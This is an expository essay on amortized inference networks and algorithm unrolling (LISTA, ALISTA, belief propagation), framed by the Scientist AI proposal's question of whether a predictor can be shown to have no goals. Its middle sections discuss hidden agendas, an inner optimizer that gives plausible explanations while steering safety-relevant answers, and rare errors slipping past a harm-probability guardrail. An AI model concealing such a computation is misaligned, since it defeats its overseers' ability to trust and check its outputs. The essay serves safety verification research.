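# Neural Networks Built to Follow Known Inference Algorithms, and Whether They Can Be Shown to Have No Goals

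## Inference networks and what it would mean to show that one has no goals

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs on example inputs. For most large networks, nobody can say in detail what computation they perform. In a smaller family of networks, designers start with a procedure that people already understand, such as an optimisation routine or a textbook graph algorithm, and build the network so that its layers mirror the procedure's steps. These networks are attractive for AI safety because people can reason about a known calculation. If a network does nothing except carry out that calculation, one might be able to show that it pursues no goals of its own.

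Much of the interest is in networks that perform inference, which means working out how probable something unobserved is, given what has been observed. A doctor who reasons from symptoms to diseases is doing inference, and so is a spam filter. Because such a system only reports probabilities, some researchers hope to make it very capable without making it an agent.

### Inference in one small case

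Suppose it rains on 20% of nights and a garden sprinkler independently runs on 10%. In the morning the grass is wet with probability 0.99 if both happened, 0.9 after rain alone, 0.8 after the sprinkler alone and 0.05 after neither, since there is sometimes dew. Someone sees wet grass in the morning. How likely is it that it rained?

Four combinations of causes could explain the wet grass. The calculation multiplies each combination's probability by the probability that it leaves the grass wet.

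| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of the combination | Probability of wet grass | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |
| yes | no | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.1620 |
| no | yes | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.0640 |
| no | no | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.0360 |

The last column adds up to 0.2818, the probability of wet grass on an arbitrary morning. The two rows with rain contribute 0.1818 of that, so

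P(rain | wet grass) = 0.1818 / 0.2818 ≈ 0.645.

The probability of 0.2 before anyone looked is the prior. The 0.645 is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis after taking the evidence into account. It is also a marginal, the probability of one variable's values after summing over all the other unknown variables. The only other unknown here is the sprinkler, which the sum has to include even though the question is not about it.

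If a neighbour now mentions that the sprinkler ran, only the first and third rows remain, and the probability of rain falls to 0.0198 / 0.0838, about 0.236. The sprinkler accounts for the wet grass, so the wet grass is now much weaker evidence for rain. Each new set of observations is a new query and needs its own sum.

With two unknown yes-or-no causes, the table has four rows, and each additional variable doubles it. Thirty variables give about a billion rows, and a hundred give about 10^30, too many for any computer to add up. Predicting effects from causes stays easy, since one only has to look up how often rain wets the grass. Inferring causes from effects is hard because the denominator sums over every possible explanation. When the variables depend on one another sparsely enough, one can regroup the sum into small pieces, as belief propagation does by passing messages between neighbouring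 variables. But there is no known way to do this for every distribution, and exact inference is in practice intractable for rich models of the world.

### Paying for inference in advance

The traditional way to avoid computing the sum is to sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move among the combinations of causes, spending time on each in proportion to its probability, and count how often it rained. They can be slow, and they can stay near one cluster of plausible explanations and rarely reach another. They also start over with every query.

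An inference network moves the work to an earlier stage. One trains a neural network to output approximate posteriors directly, so that the cost of inference falls mostly in training and each later query needs little more than a single pass through the network. The usual name for this is amortized inference. On the lawn it would go as follows. Simulate a million mornings from the six probabilities above. About 281,800 of them will have wet grass, and on about 181,800 of those it will have rained. Show the network a wet lawn, let it output a number q for the probability of rain, and charge a penalty of −log q if it rained in that simulation and −log(1 − q) if it did not. The average penalty on wet mornings is

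−0.645 log q − 0.355 log(1 − q),

and this is smallest at q = 0.645. The network never receives Bayes' rule or the table, yet the answer with the lowest penalty is the posterior.

With a hundred variables, the simulations can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the network has to generalise from regularities in the ones it was trained on. Its answers are therefore approximate, and the training procedure does not fix how it computes them, so two networks with the same penalty may work in quite different ways. These differences matter a great deal to someone who wants to know what else the network might be doing, though they hardly matter to someone who just wants a forecast.

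### The Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes the best-known plan for building advanced AI around such a network. It calls the system a Scientist AI and presents it as an alternative to systems that act autonomously in the world. The system has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories of cause and effect that might explain them, each weighted by its posterior probability under a prior that favours shorter theories. An inference machine takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, averaging over the theories instead of picking one. If two theories fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, the machine returns an intermediate probability of harm, whereas an ordinary network might settle on either theory with full confidence.

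The proposal calls for a neural network in the second part because the sum is intractable, and it explains this with the same rain and wet grass example. It also points out that a theory can be small enough to read while the machinery that draws conclusions from it is enormous. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network. Physical laws are short, but using them to predict how a large molecule behaves takes a great deal of computation. Since the theory can supply unlimited simulated training examples, more computing power should keep bringing the inference network closer to the one correct probability for each query.

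The safety argument rests on an account of agency that Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues restate in *The Scientist AI* (2026), an overview from LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. They hold that agency has three pillars, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. Goal-directedness is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that serves them. They define a goal-directed agent more exactly as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal.

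A chess engine is goal-directed in this sense because it favours winning over losing. A classifier trained with the logarithmic penalty above is not, but it gains a preference if the designer doubles the weight on one class. In the lawn example, doubling the penalty for missing rain moves the best output on a wet morning from 0.645 to 2 × 0.645 / (1 + 0.645), or about 0.784. The network is no less accurate by the measure it trained on, but its answers now lean towards one outcome for a reason unrelated to the evidence. A gardener who hates unnecessary watering might want that preference, but nobody would notice it by looking at a single answer.

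The Scientist AI is supposed to score high on intelligence and low on the other two pillars. Its only action is to return probabilities, and it keeps no memory between queries, so the same query always gets the same answer. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that removing any one pillar would prevent most kinds of loss of control, and that constraining two gives some redundancy. In the 2026 overview, the system consists of an estimator, which supplies the probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses and lines of reasoning for the estimator to check.

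One change is to the training data. Much of what people write is false or self-interested, and a network that learns to continue such text may learn its writers' habits. LawZero's remedy, contextualization, rewrites a claim as a record that a certain source made it. For example, "The Sun revolves around the Earth" becomes "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth," which is true even though the original claim is false. Whether the original claim is true becomes an unobserved variable, which the network infers as it would any other.

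The other is consequence invariance, which means that nothing in the training signal may depend on what happened in the world because of the estimator's predictions. This rules out reinforcement learning on downstream results, which rewards a system for the effects of its outputs. Fornasiere and colleagues reason that an estimator starting from random weights has no coherent goals, and neither does the ideal it trains towards, so the danger is that it acquires some during training. Withholding feedback about consequences removes the most obvious source of such goals.

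The 2025 proposal discusses several ways agency could still arise. Even a system that only answers questions affects the world, because people use its predictions to make decisions. Training that rewarded long-term accuracy would therefore reward making the world more predictable. Some forecasts also make themselves true. An election forecast may sway the election, so several different forecasts could each be correct once given, which leaves the system a choice among them. A question with contradictory conditions has no defined answer (the formula becomes zero divided by zero), so any output would satisfy the training objective. The proposed defences are a fixed objective on a fixed dataset, hypothetical questions in which the answer has no influence on events, and screening for inconsistent queries. All are meant to ensure that each query has exactly one right output, so that the system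 has nothing to choose. LawZero concedes that getting accurate answers to the hypothetical questions remains an open problem.

If all of these defences work, they show that the *target* of training has no preferences. The trained network only approximates that target, and the remaining worry is about how the two differ.

### Where the proposal leaves the weights

Bengio and colleagues expect people to be able to understand only part of the Scientist AI. Its theories should be interpretable, since they take the form of compact causal statements in words or mathematics. The inference machine's direct answers may often be more precise than an account in terms of causes and effects, but they "will generally remain uninterpretable". Bengio and colleagues compare this with a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water but cannot put into words the quick intuitions that guide her in daily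 life. They say the inference machinery does not need to be as interpretable as the causal structure. A user who wants reasons can ask the system for a justification, and then for a more detailed justification of any step in it.

Asking the network to justify an answer is useful for checking an argument, but it is weaker evidence about the network itself, because the justification is also an output of the weights whose working is in doubt.

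The 2025 paper gives some reasons to expect no hidden agenda. A theory that contains one takes longer to write down, and ten extra bits of description cut its prior probability by a factor of 1,024. The inference network also always has too little computing capacity for its task, so any computation spent on scheming would make it less accurate elsewhere. The first reason applies only to theories, not to the network's weights. The second does apply to the weights, but it only helps if the hidden computation is large. A long-range plan for taking power might need that much computation, but a simple rule that skewed a few rare answers would barely reduce accuracy, and the paper calls for more research on this threat.

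The group's next major paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses the problem directly. It defines a predictor Q that approximates an exact Bayesian posterior Pₙ, and it requires a training objective that reaches zero only when the two agree on every query. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes plain-language statements that bear on a query, and Q assigns each of them a probability. If Q relies on an agentic explanation that it can put into words, that explanation should then appear where people can audit it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this does not fully solve eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what its internal states represent, because some of those states may have no verbal form. They write that an "implementation-level inner optimizer in Q's weights" remains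 possible. An inner optimizer is a search process that forms inside the network during training and selects outputs by its own criterion. This one would give mostly coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

Their reply is a bound, under stated assumptions, on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the plain-language summary, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of larger agentic systems built on the predictor. Such a bound applies to what training is likely to produce and does not show whether a particular trained network is dangerous.

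The paper does usefully point out, though, that a malicious process hidden in the weights would be a deviation of Q from Pₙ, not a property of Pₙ itself. Ruling this out for a given network would require knowing how Q relates to Pₙ across all the queries the network might receive.

### What a verifier would have to show

Three conditions must hold to establish that a trained inference network has no goals.

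The verifier must first know what function the network computes, meaning its output for every possible input. In the lawn example, the grass may be wet, dry or unobserved and the sprinkler on, off or unobserved. This makes nine possible queries about rain, and the verifier can easily compare all nine outputs with the exact sums. A hundred such variables make 3^100 queries, about 5 × 10^47, and any test set covers only a tiny fraction of them. Past a small size, the verifier therefore needs an argument about how the network computes, which testing can only support.

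This function must also contain no preference over outcomes. A network could compute something well understood and still fail here, as the one that reports 0.784 for rain does. An exact posterior might also fail indirectly, if someone had chosen the prior or the data so that valid conclusions from them steered people towards a particular result. The 2026 safety paper mentions this possibility and sets it aside. It is also hard to settle the matter by looking for goals inside an ordinary network. A good predictor has to model people and other AI systems that plan and deceive, so it will contain representations of plans and deceptions. Finding one does not show whether the network is describing an agent or behaving as one.

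Finally, nothing else in the weights may affect the output. Knowing the function exactly for every input would establish this, because anything else in the weights would then change no answer. Verifiers will rarely know that much. More often they will have an account of the main computation and a measured level of error, and something else in the weights could be causing part of that error. A guardrail, for example, might block any action whose estimated probability of harm is 5% or more. If the network's answers may be off by one percentage point, an action with a posterior probability of harm of 5.5% could be estimated at 4.9% and pass. Lowering the threshold to 4% prevents this if the one-point limit holds for every input, even when all the errors lean the same way. Bengio and colleagues recommended conservative thresholds of this kind in 2025. The lower threshold isn't enough if one point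 is only the typical error, since a network could be very accurate on average and far off on a few rare queries. The accuracy guarantee in the 2026 paper is of this second sort. It covers the distribution of queries that users are likely to send, and for any network with finite training it allows for rare queries on which the network is overconfident.

The test is whether the network's output depends on anything besides the evidence and the stated model. The verifier can apply this test without deciding what a goal is. That makes the question narrower and perhaps tractable.

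One proposed way to make it tractable is to design a legible network, whose parts correspond to steps and quantities of a procedure that people already understand. For the lawn, one layer would multiply each combination's probability by its chance of wetting the grass, a second would add up the rows with rain and, separately, the rows without, and a third would divide to get the probability of rain. On a wet morning, a verifier could read off 0.1818 and 0.1000 after the second layer and know what each stands for. Training would set only the model's six probabilities, each of which a person could inspect and dispute. An ordinary network for the same task could have thousands of weights, none of which stands for anything in particular.

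Under this approach, the verifier only has to check that the network matches a stated algorithm, rather than discover the function it computes. People can then look for preferences by studying the algorithm on paper. The algorithm multiplies, adds and divides probabilities, and none of these steps includes a term for how desirable an outcome is. A doubled penalty for failing to predict rain would have to appear as a distorted value in one of the six probabilities. There are few other places where something could influence the output.

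The Scientist AI papers make the theories and the explanations that accompany an answer legible, but leave the inference machine opaque. The 2026 paper argues that its predictor need not be less expressive than a standard language model with the same architectures, data and computing power. Legible design would make the inference machine readable too, which may not be practical for large problems. The three-layer lawn network works because its table has only four rows. With a hundred variables, computing the exact sum is infeasible, so the network would have to follow an approximate procedure whose errors people understand. Most of the candidates reach their answer by repeating a simple step many times.

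## Turning an iterative algorithm into network layers

Many solvers apply the same small calculation to their own output until the answer stops changing. Algorithm unrolling, or deep unfolding, turns each repetition into one layer of a neural network, and some of the calculation's constants are then learned from data. Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced it in 2010 to speed up sparse coding, a signal-processing problem that much of the theory still focuses on.

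*Algorithm Unrolling* (Monga, Li and Eldar, 2019) reviews the method across imaging, medical scanning and speech, and the steps are much the same in each field. The designer writes down a model of how the data arise, picks an iterative solver for it, and chooses how many iterations the network will run, which fixes its depth. The designer then decides which of the solver's constants training may change and whether all layers share them. Finally, training adjusts those constants together, using back-propagation through all the layers to compute how changing each one would affect the final error.

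### The model and its solver

Sparse coding explains an input as a sum of a few ingredients. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image patch. The dictionary D is a matrix whose columns are the available ingredients, usually more of them than there are numbers in x. The code z lists how much of each column to use, so that Dz comes close to x. With so many columns, infinitely many codes fit equally well. The usual way to choose among them, the Lasso, takes the code that minimises

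F(z) = ½‖x − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is half the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes most of the coefficients to exactly zero.

This is a form of inference. Suppose the noise in x is Gaussian with variance 1, and the prior probability of a coefficient falls off as exp(−λ|z|). Then F is the negative log posterior, up to a constant, so the Lasso picks the code with the highest posterior. It returns only this code, without its probability, so it does less than the network that forecast rain from wet grass.

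F is awkward to minimise because the columns overlap, and the best amount of one depends on the amounts of the others. The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) gets round this by minimising a simpler function at each step. Let z_t be the current code and r = x − Dz_t the part of the input it leaves unexplained. For any other code z,

½‖x − Dz‖² = ½‖r‖² − (z − z_t)·Dᵀr + ½‖D(z − z_t)‖².

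Only the last term ties the coefficients together. It can never exceed (L/2)‖z − z_t‖², where L is the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, so ISTA puts that larger term in its place. Each coefficient then has a small problem of its own, with an exact solution. Writing α for the step size 1/L, the new code is

z_{t+1} = S(z_t + αDᵀr, αλ), where S(u, θ) = sign(u) · max(|u| − θ, 0).

The update moves each coefficient according to how well its column matches the unexplained part. It then applies S, called soft-thresholding, which shrinks the coefficient towards zero by αλ, or sets it to zero if its magnitude is below αλ. Because the simpler function equals F at z_t and is nowhere below F, minimising it can never raise F.

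For a dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the input (1, 0) and a penalty of 0.1, L is 2, so the step is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.05. The code starts at zero. The inner products of the columns with the input are (1, 0, 0.6). Half of that is (0.5, 0, 0.3), and shrinking by the threshold gives (0.45, 0, 0.25). This code reconstructs (0.60, 0.20), leaving a remainder of (0.40, −0.20). The inner products of the columns with the remainder are (0.40, −0.20, 0.08). Adding half of these to the code gives (0.65, −0.10, 0.29), and shrinking gives (0.60, −0.05, 0.24). The second column now has a negative coefficient, which cancels some of the upward component that the third column added.

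| Iteration | Code | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | 0.500 |
| 1 | (0.45, 0, 0.25) | 0.170 |
| 2 | (0.60, −0.05, 0.24) | 0.132 |
| 5 | (0.76, −0.06, 0.15) | 0.110 |
| 8 | (0.83, 0, 0.06) | 0.099 |
| 11 | (0.88, 0, 0) | 0.095 |
| Solution | (0.90, 0, 0) | 0.095 |

ISTA needs eleven iterations to clear the two unwanted columns. After that, the error in the first coefficient halves each time.

We can check this solution by hand. The code (0.9, 0, 0) leaves a residual of (0.1, 0), whose inner products with the three columns are 0.1, 0 and 0.06. The code is a minimum because the inner product is exactly λ for the column in use and less than λ for the others. Another iteration would add 0.1α to the first coefficient and then subtract 0.1α, so the solution stays the same for any step size α.

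### From iterations to layers

Collecting terms, one iteration becomes

z_{t+1} = S(Wx + Vz_t, θ), with W = αDᵀ, V = I − αDᵀD and θ = αλ.

This is a matrix multiplication followed by a fixed nonlinear function, as in an ordinary network layer. In the example, V has 0.5 along its diagonal, −0.3 between the first and third columns and −0.4 between the second and third. The negative entries mean that using one column to explain the input reduces the use of columns that overlap with it, much as learning that the sprinkler ran made rain less likely.

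A stack of sixteen such layers computes exactly what sixteen iterations of ISTA compute. Gregor and LeCun's learned ISTA (LISTA) network has the same form but learns W, V and θ from data. A designer can initialize these to ISTA's values, so that the network is a working solver before training.

Monga and colleagues report that Gregor and LeCun's network reached a given accuracy about 20 times faster than an accelerated version of ISTA. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) reports that trained networks usually have 10 to 20 layers and match the accuracy that ISTA reaches in 10 to 100 times as many iterations. Both comparisons use new inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data.

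### What learned constants can speed up

Part of the gain comes from longer steps. The step 1/L is short enough to be safe in the worst direction, which may involve every column. When the code uses only a set S of columns, the safe step is 1/L_S, where L_S is the largest eigenvalue for those columns alone and is often much smaller than L. In the example, L_S is 1 once only the first column remains, so a step of 1 is safe. The twelfth iteration would then land exactly on 0.9, whereas steps of 1/L only halve the error each time.

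*Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) calculates how much longer the steps can be. For large dictionaries with random Gaussian entries, with γ columns per input number and a fraction ζ of them in use, L_S/L approaches ((1 + √(ζγ)) / (1 + √γ))². With 500 columns, 250 input numbers and a tenth of the columns in use, the formula gives 0.36, which allows steps about 2.8 times as long. Ablin and colleagues first designed a solver that computes L_S at each iteration, takes the long step, and falls back to 1/L if the new code uses a column outside S. No iteration of this solver can raise F. Because the eigenvalues take a lot of computation for large problems, they then trained a network to learn one step size per layer. The network has no fallback, so it loses the guarantee that F never rises.

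Learned thresholds also help. ISTA spent most of its eleven iterations removing columns that didn't belong in the solution, and a high early threshold keeps them out. With a step of 1 and thresholds of 0.6, 0.36, 0.216 and so on, each 0.6 times the last, the first layer gives (0.4, 0, 0), the second (0.64, 0, 0) and the third (0.784, 0, 0). The error shrinks by 40% per layer and the other coefficients stay at zero. The first coefficient approaches 1 instead of the Lasso's 0.9, because the shrinkage disappears as the thresholds fall to zero. If the input really came from one unit of the first column, 1 is the better answer.

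Learned constants can also produce a shortcut, a computation that gives the right answers in training without following the intended algorithm. If the training inputs are just the three dictionary columns, a single layer with a step of 4.5 and a threshold of 3.6 returns the exact Lasso solution for all three, with 0.9 in the right place and zeros elsewhere. But for the input (2, 0), the layer returns (5.4, 0, 1.8), while the Lasso solution is (1.9, 0, 0). If the layer is placed after one that has already found the right code for (1, 0), it turns (0.9, 0, 0) into zeros.

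This network found a shortcut with only two learned parameters, so having few parameters does not rule out shortcuts. Tying the threshold to the step, as ISTA does, helps more. A single tied layer turns the input (1, 0) into (0.9α, 0, 0.5α), which is wrong for every positive α. A tied network needs several layers to do well, and each layer leaves a correct solution unchanged.

### How much to learn

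Chen and colleagues ran their simulations on 16-layer networks, with inputs of 250 numbers and codes of 500. At that size, W has 125,000 entries and V has 250,000. The designer's choices lead to very different networks.

| What training sets | Learned numbers |
|---|---|
| One step size per layer, threshold tied to it | 16 |
| One step size and one threshold per layer | 32 |
| W and V, shared by all layers | 375,000 and a threshold |
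| A separate W for each layer, with V computed from it | 2 million and 16 thresholds |
| A separate W and V for each layer | 6 million and 16 thresholds |

A person can print 32 learned constants on one page and plot how the steps and thresholds change with depth, but can't usefully do this with six million. LISTA's total also grows fast with the size of the problem, because the number of entries in V is the square of the code length. *Deep Sparse Coding Using Optimized Linear Expansion of Thresholds* (2017) describes this drawback and an intermediate approach, due to Kamilov and Mansour. In their approach, training shapes the thresholding function itself as a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, which a person can still look at.

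The choice affects how easy the network is to understand, and sources differ on it. Monga and colleagues hold that an unrolled network is interpretable because it is an algorithm with tuned parameters, and they recommend small departures from the original algorithm to improve performance. *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, a set of lecture notes by Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), also counts interpretability among the method's advantages, but adds that separate parameters for each layer amount to a different penalty at each step, so the network no longer minimises any one fixed function. The loss of a fixed function matters more to someone who wants to study the algorithm on paper, because F is what they would have analysed. If sixteen layers follow sixteen different penalties, the verifier has to analyse their combined effect.

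ISTA uses the dictionary D directly, so one can replace it if the measuring equipment changes. LISTA's learned matrices W and V mix the dictionary with whatever else the network learned in training, so a new dictionary generally requires retraining. Networks that learn only step sizes keep D intact, which Ablin and colleagues count as a major benefit. *Ada-LISTA* (2020) instead gives the network the dictionary as an input alongside the signal.

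### What the network trains to output

LISTA training is usually supervised. The designer generates random codes, computes the inputs they would produce, and penalises the squared distance between the network's output and the original code. The alternative is to penalise F itself, which needs no known codes.

The two training losses lead to different answers. Minimising F trains the network to approximate the Lasso solution, which is the most probable code under the prior that the penalty implies. Minimising squared distance to the original codes moves the network's output towards their average given the input, which is the mean of the posterior under the training distribution. With enough capacity, the network would learn this mean regardless of the Lasso solution. In the small example, the training target for the first entry of the code (1, 0, 0) is 1, while the Lasso gives 0.9.

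In *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025), supervised and unsupervised training gave different results even when only the step sizes were learned. Steps from supervised training did not minimise the Lasso objective. Steps from unsupervised training were fitted to minimise it after a few iterations, and because training added one layer at a time, this held for the intermediate layers too. The paper also unrolled a related solver that leaves large coefficients unchanged instead of shrinking them. This solver's objective has several local minima, and its learned steps tended to be longer than 1/L, which may help it escape the poor ones.

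Whether a network "solves the Lasso by unrolled ISTA" depends on the loss it was trained on. With the supervised loss, the architecture comes from the Lasso but the training target comes from a different problem, so the network shouldn't be judged by how closely it matches the Lasso solution.

For either loss, Melnyk and Neumayer recommend training in stages, starting with a single layer. After adding each new layer, one trains only the new parameters, then trains all the parameters together at a falling learning rate before adding the next layer. They report that this improves results in practice, especially for deep networks.

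### Learned denoisers inside a solver

Soft-thresholding can also be understood as denoising, which allows much larger learned parts to take its place. S(u, θ) is the z that minimises ½(z − u)² + θ|z|, so it estimates an entry of a sparse vector from a noisy copy u. ISTA therefore alternates between fitting the measurements and removing noise. No simple formula describes what a clean photograph or medical scan looks like, and a trained neural network denoises these images far better than thresholding does.

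Scarlett, Heckel and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems*, describe denoising as the seemingly simplest inverse problem and a powerful building block for harder ones. In the plug-and-play approach, the designer trains a denoiser separately and inserts it unchanged at every iteration of a solver. Other designers train the denoiser as part of the solver. Monga and colleagues describe a system by Adler and colleagues for low-dose X-ray tomography that replaces the solver's cleaning steps with small convolutional networks and trains them together with the solver's constants. They also describe a deblurring network by Schuler and colleagues in which a learned network extracts image features, while exact least-squares calculations estimate the blur and recover the picture.

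Some of the algorithm's mathematical properties still hold after the substitution if the designer constrains the denoiser. Melnyk and Neumayer show that a denoiser built as the gradient of a strongly convex function corresponds to a definite penalty, which one can compute numerically even though nobody wrote it down. The solver then minimises a fixed objective again. In their test on blurred and downsampled images, a classical penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels scored 25.84 decibels, where higher means closer to the original. The best learned denoiser scored 27.25, and a version with an extra training stage to limit how strongly the denoiser can amplify changes in its input scored 26.39. The extra constraint therefore removed more than half of the learned denoiser's improvement over the classical penalty.

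Even so, measurements usually don't determine the whole answer. In the small example, adding any multiple of (0.6, 0.8, −1) to the code leaves Dz unchanged, because the third column of D is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The measurement-fitting step can't correct an error in that direction, so the answer there depends entirely on the cleaning step. Soft-thresholding sets it with a one-line penalty, but a learned denoiser sets it with thousands or millions of weights, and the exact steps around the denoiser don't limit the result in that direction. Melnyk and Neumayer give the medical example of a doctor who needs to know whether an abnormality in a reconstructed scan is physical or was produced by the method.

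### What the weights of a good LISTA must look like

Theorems about LISTA show that even if training can choose W and V freely, the weights must follow a particular pattern for the network to perform well in a strict sense.

Chen and colleagues considered noiseless inputs x = Dz, where the code z has bounded size and at most s nonzero entries, with s at least 2. They showed that if V stays bounded and the network's output converges uniformly to the true code as the number of layers grows without limit, then the thresholds must tend to zero and V must approach I − WD. Uniform convergence means that the error tends to zero even for the worst such code. The second condition is called weight coupling, and ISTA satisfies it exactly, since its matrices are W = αDᵀ and V = I − αDᵀD.

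The proof compares a code with the same code doubled. The output barely changes from one deep layer to the next, so for a code z with positive entries the layer must nearly satisfy (I − V − WD)z = −θ on those entries. Doubling z doubles the left side but not the threshold θ, so the equation can hold for both codes only if θ is close to zero. The left side must then be close to zero for every sparse code, so the matrix I − V − WD must also be close to zero.

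Chen and colleagues also checked this on a trained 16-layer network. Both the thresholds and the gap between V and I − WD fell towards zero with depth, though training did not enforce either. Building the coupling in from the start removed V as a separate set of weights. This did not reduce the final accuracy, and it made the intermediate layers more accurate.

A coupled layer has a readable form,

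z_{t+1} = S(z_t + W(x − Dz_t), θ),

in which the network compares its reconstruction with the input and corrects the code. W is still free, though, and at the size above it has 125,000 entries per layer. So the theorem guarantees the outline of the algorithm and leaves open how the correction works. It also starts from perfect recovery of every sparse code in the limit of infinite depth. A low average error on a test set is much weaker evidence than that, and the shortcut with a step of 4.5 had no error at all on its training inputs.

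A companion theorem shows that, for sufficiently sparse codes, some choice of coupled weights W and thresholds reduces the error by a constant factor per layer until it reaches a floor set by the noise. Melnyk and Neumayer give a version with an explicit condition, (2s − 1)μ < 1, where μ is the generalised coherence of D, which measures how much its columns interfere with each other under the best choice of W. The thresholds in the proof follow the worst error that any allowed code could still have, so each is just high enough to keep unwanted columns out, as in the example where each threshold was 0.6 times the last. Nobody can compute these worst errors directly, so training has to approximate the thresholds.

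The condition limits the theorem to codes with at most 11 nonzero entries when the input has 250 numbers and WD has 500 columns. WD has ones on its diagonal but rank at most 250, which forces μ to be at least about 0.045. The codes in Chen and colleagues' simulations had 50 nonzero entries on average, and the trained networks still converged at roughly the predicted kind of rate. The proof therefore does not explain the networks' success at the sizes where people tested them.

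The theorem shows that a suitable W exists, and *ALISTA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) computes one instead of learning it. It solves an optimisation problem that uses the dictionary but no data, making each row of W match its own dictionary column exactly and the other columns as little as possible. Training then sets only one step size and one threshold per layer, the 32 numbers in the table. Liu and colleagues report accuracy comparable to full LISTA and keep the guarantee of a constant-factor improvement per layer. At least for this problem, nearly all of the learned parameters can be removed with little apparent loss of accuracy. The method assumes that the designer knows the dictionary and that the codes are sparse enough. For cases where the dictionary is slightly wrong, Liu and colleagues also propose training the calculation of W jointly with the network.

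Ablin and colleagues asked what weights a network must have to solve the Lasso. They assumed a coupled network whose parameters converge as depth grows and whose output converges to the Lasso solution uniformly over all inputs of a standard scale, for a dictionary of distinct unit-length columns. Under these assumptions, W must approach (θ/λ)Dᵀ in the deep layers. Only the step size θ/λ is then left to learn, and the deep layers are iterations of ISTA.

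The small example shows why. If the input changes from (1, 0) to (1, 0.04), the Lasso solution is still (0.9, 0, 0), because the extra 0.04 is perpendicular to the first column and too small to make another coefficient nonzero. A layer that leaves correct solutions unchanged must therefore give the same first coefficient for both inputs. That is possible only if the first row of W has a zero in its second place, so the row must point along (1, 0), which is the first column. The same argument applies to every column.

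By this theorem, ALISTA's computed W cannot solve the Lasso, since its rows do not generally point along the dictionary's columns. In Ablin and colleagues' experiments, ALISTA failed to converge when they trained it on F, though it recovers the original codes well. These results are compatible because the Lasso solution and the original codes are different targets. On the Lasso, the network that learned only step sizes did best when the penalty was high and the codes very sparse. Full LISTA did better at a low penalty, where there was little room for longer steps. The theorem does not cover early layers, which may make much of the progress toward the solution at a realistic depth.

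For networks of fixed depth, newer guarantees mostly concern how well performance carries over to new data. Atwi and Berkels (2025), in *A generalization bound for exit wave reconstruction via deep unfolding*, unrolled a solver that recovers an electron wave from microscope images that record only its intensity. All layers of their network share one learned dictionary of perpendicular unit columns, and the step sizes are fixed. They prove an upper bound on the gap between the error on training data and the expected error on new data. The bound grows at most with the square root of the depth and shrinks with the square root of the number of training examples. Like the accuracy guarantee for the Scientist AI's predictor, it covers average error, not the error on every input.

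They also studied what happens when the learned dictionary is slightly off. Their analysis allows the effect on the output to grow exponentially with the number of layers, and their numerical experiments supported exponential growth. In a network like theirs, a learned matrix that looks nearly identical to the intended one doesn't guarantee nearly identical outputs. How close the two matrices must be depends on the depth and has to be worked out for each solver.

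## Turning belief propagation into a network

Unlike ISTA, belief propagation returns marginals, so it is a natural algorithm to unroll into an interpretable inference network. Several groups have replaced some of its arithmetic with learned components, and how much of the original algorithm remains after training depends on where those components are.

### Factor graphs and messages

A factor graph describes a probability distribution as a set of variables joined by factors. Each factor is a table that scores every combination of values of a few variables. The probability of a full assignment x is the product of all its scores, divided by the total over every assignment:

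p(x) = (1/Z) ∏ₐ fₐ(xₐ).

Here xₐ is the set of variables that factor a touches. Z, the partition function, is the sum that becomes intractable in large models. In the lawn example, rain and the sprinkler each have a factor holding their prior probabilities. Once someone has seen wet grass, a third factor joins the two variables and holds the probability of wet grass for each of their four combinations.

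Belief propagation sends messages in both directions along every edge of this graph. A message to or from variable i contains one number for each value that i can take. There are two message equations:

m_{i→a}(xᵢ) = ∏_{c≠a} m_{c→i}(xᵢ)

m_{a→i}(xᵢ) = Σ fₐ(xₐ) ∏_{j≠i} m_{j→a}(xⱼ)

In the first equation, a variable multiplies together the messages from all its factors except the one it is sending to. In the second, a factor multiplies its table by the messages from its other variables and then sums over those variables' values. The algorithm usually starts with every message set to ones and repeats the two equations until the messages stop changing. The estimated marginal, called the belief, is then the product of everything that arrives at the variable, scaled to add up to one:

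bᵢ(xᵢ) ∝ ∏ₐ m_{a→i}(xᵢ).

In the lawn example, the wet-grass factor sends the rain variable a message of 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.909 for "yes" and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125 for "no". Multiplying these by the priors of 0.2 and 0.8 gives 0.1818 and 0.1000, the same two numbers as before, and normalizing them gives a posterior probability of rain of 0.645.

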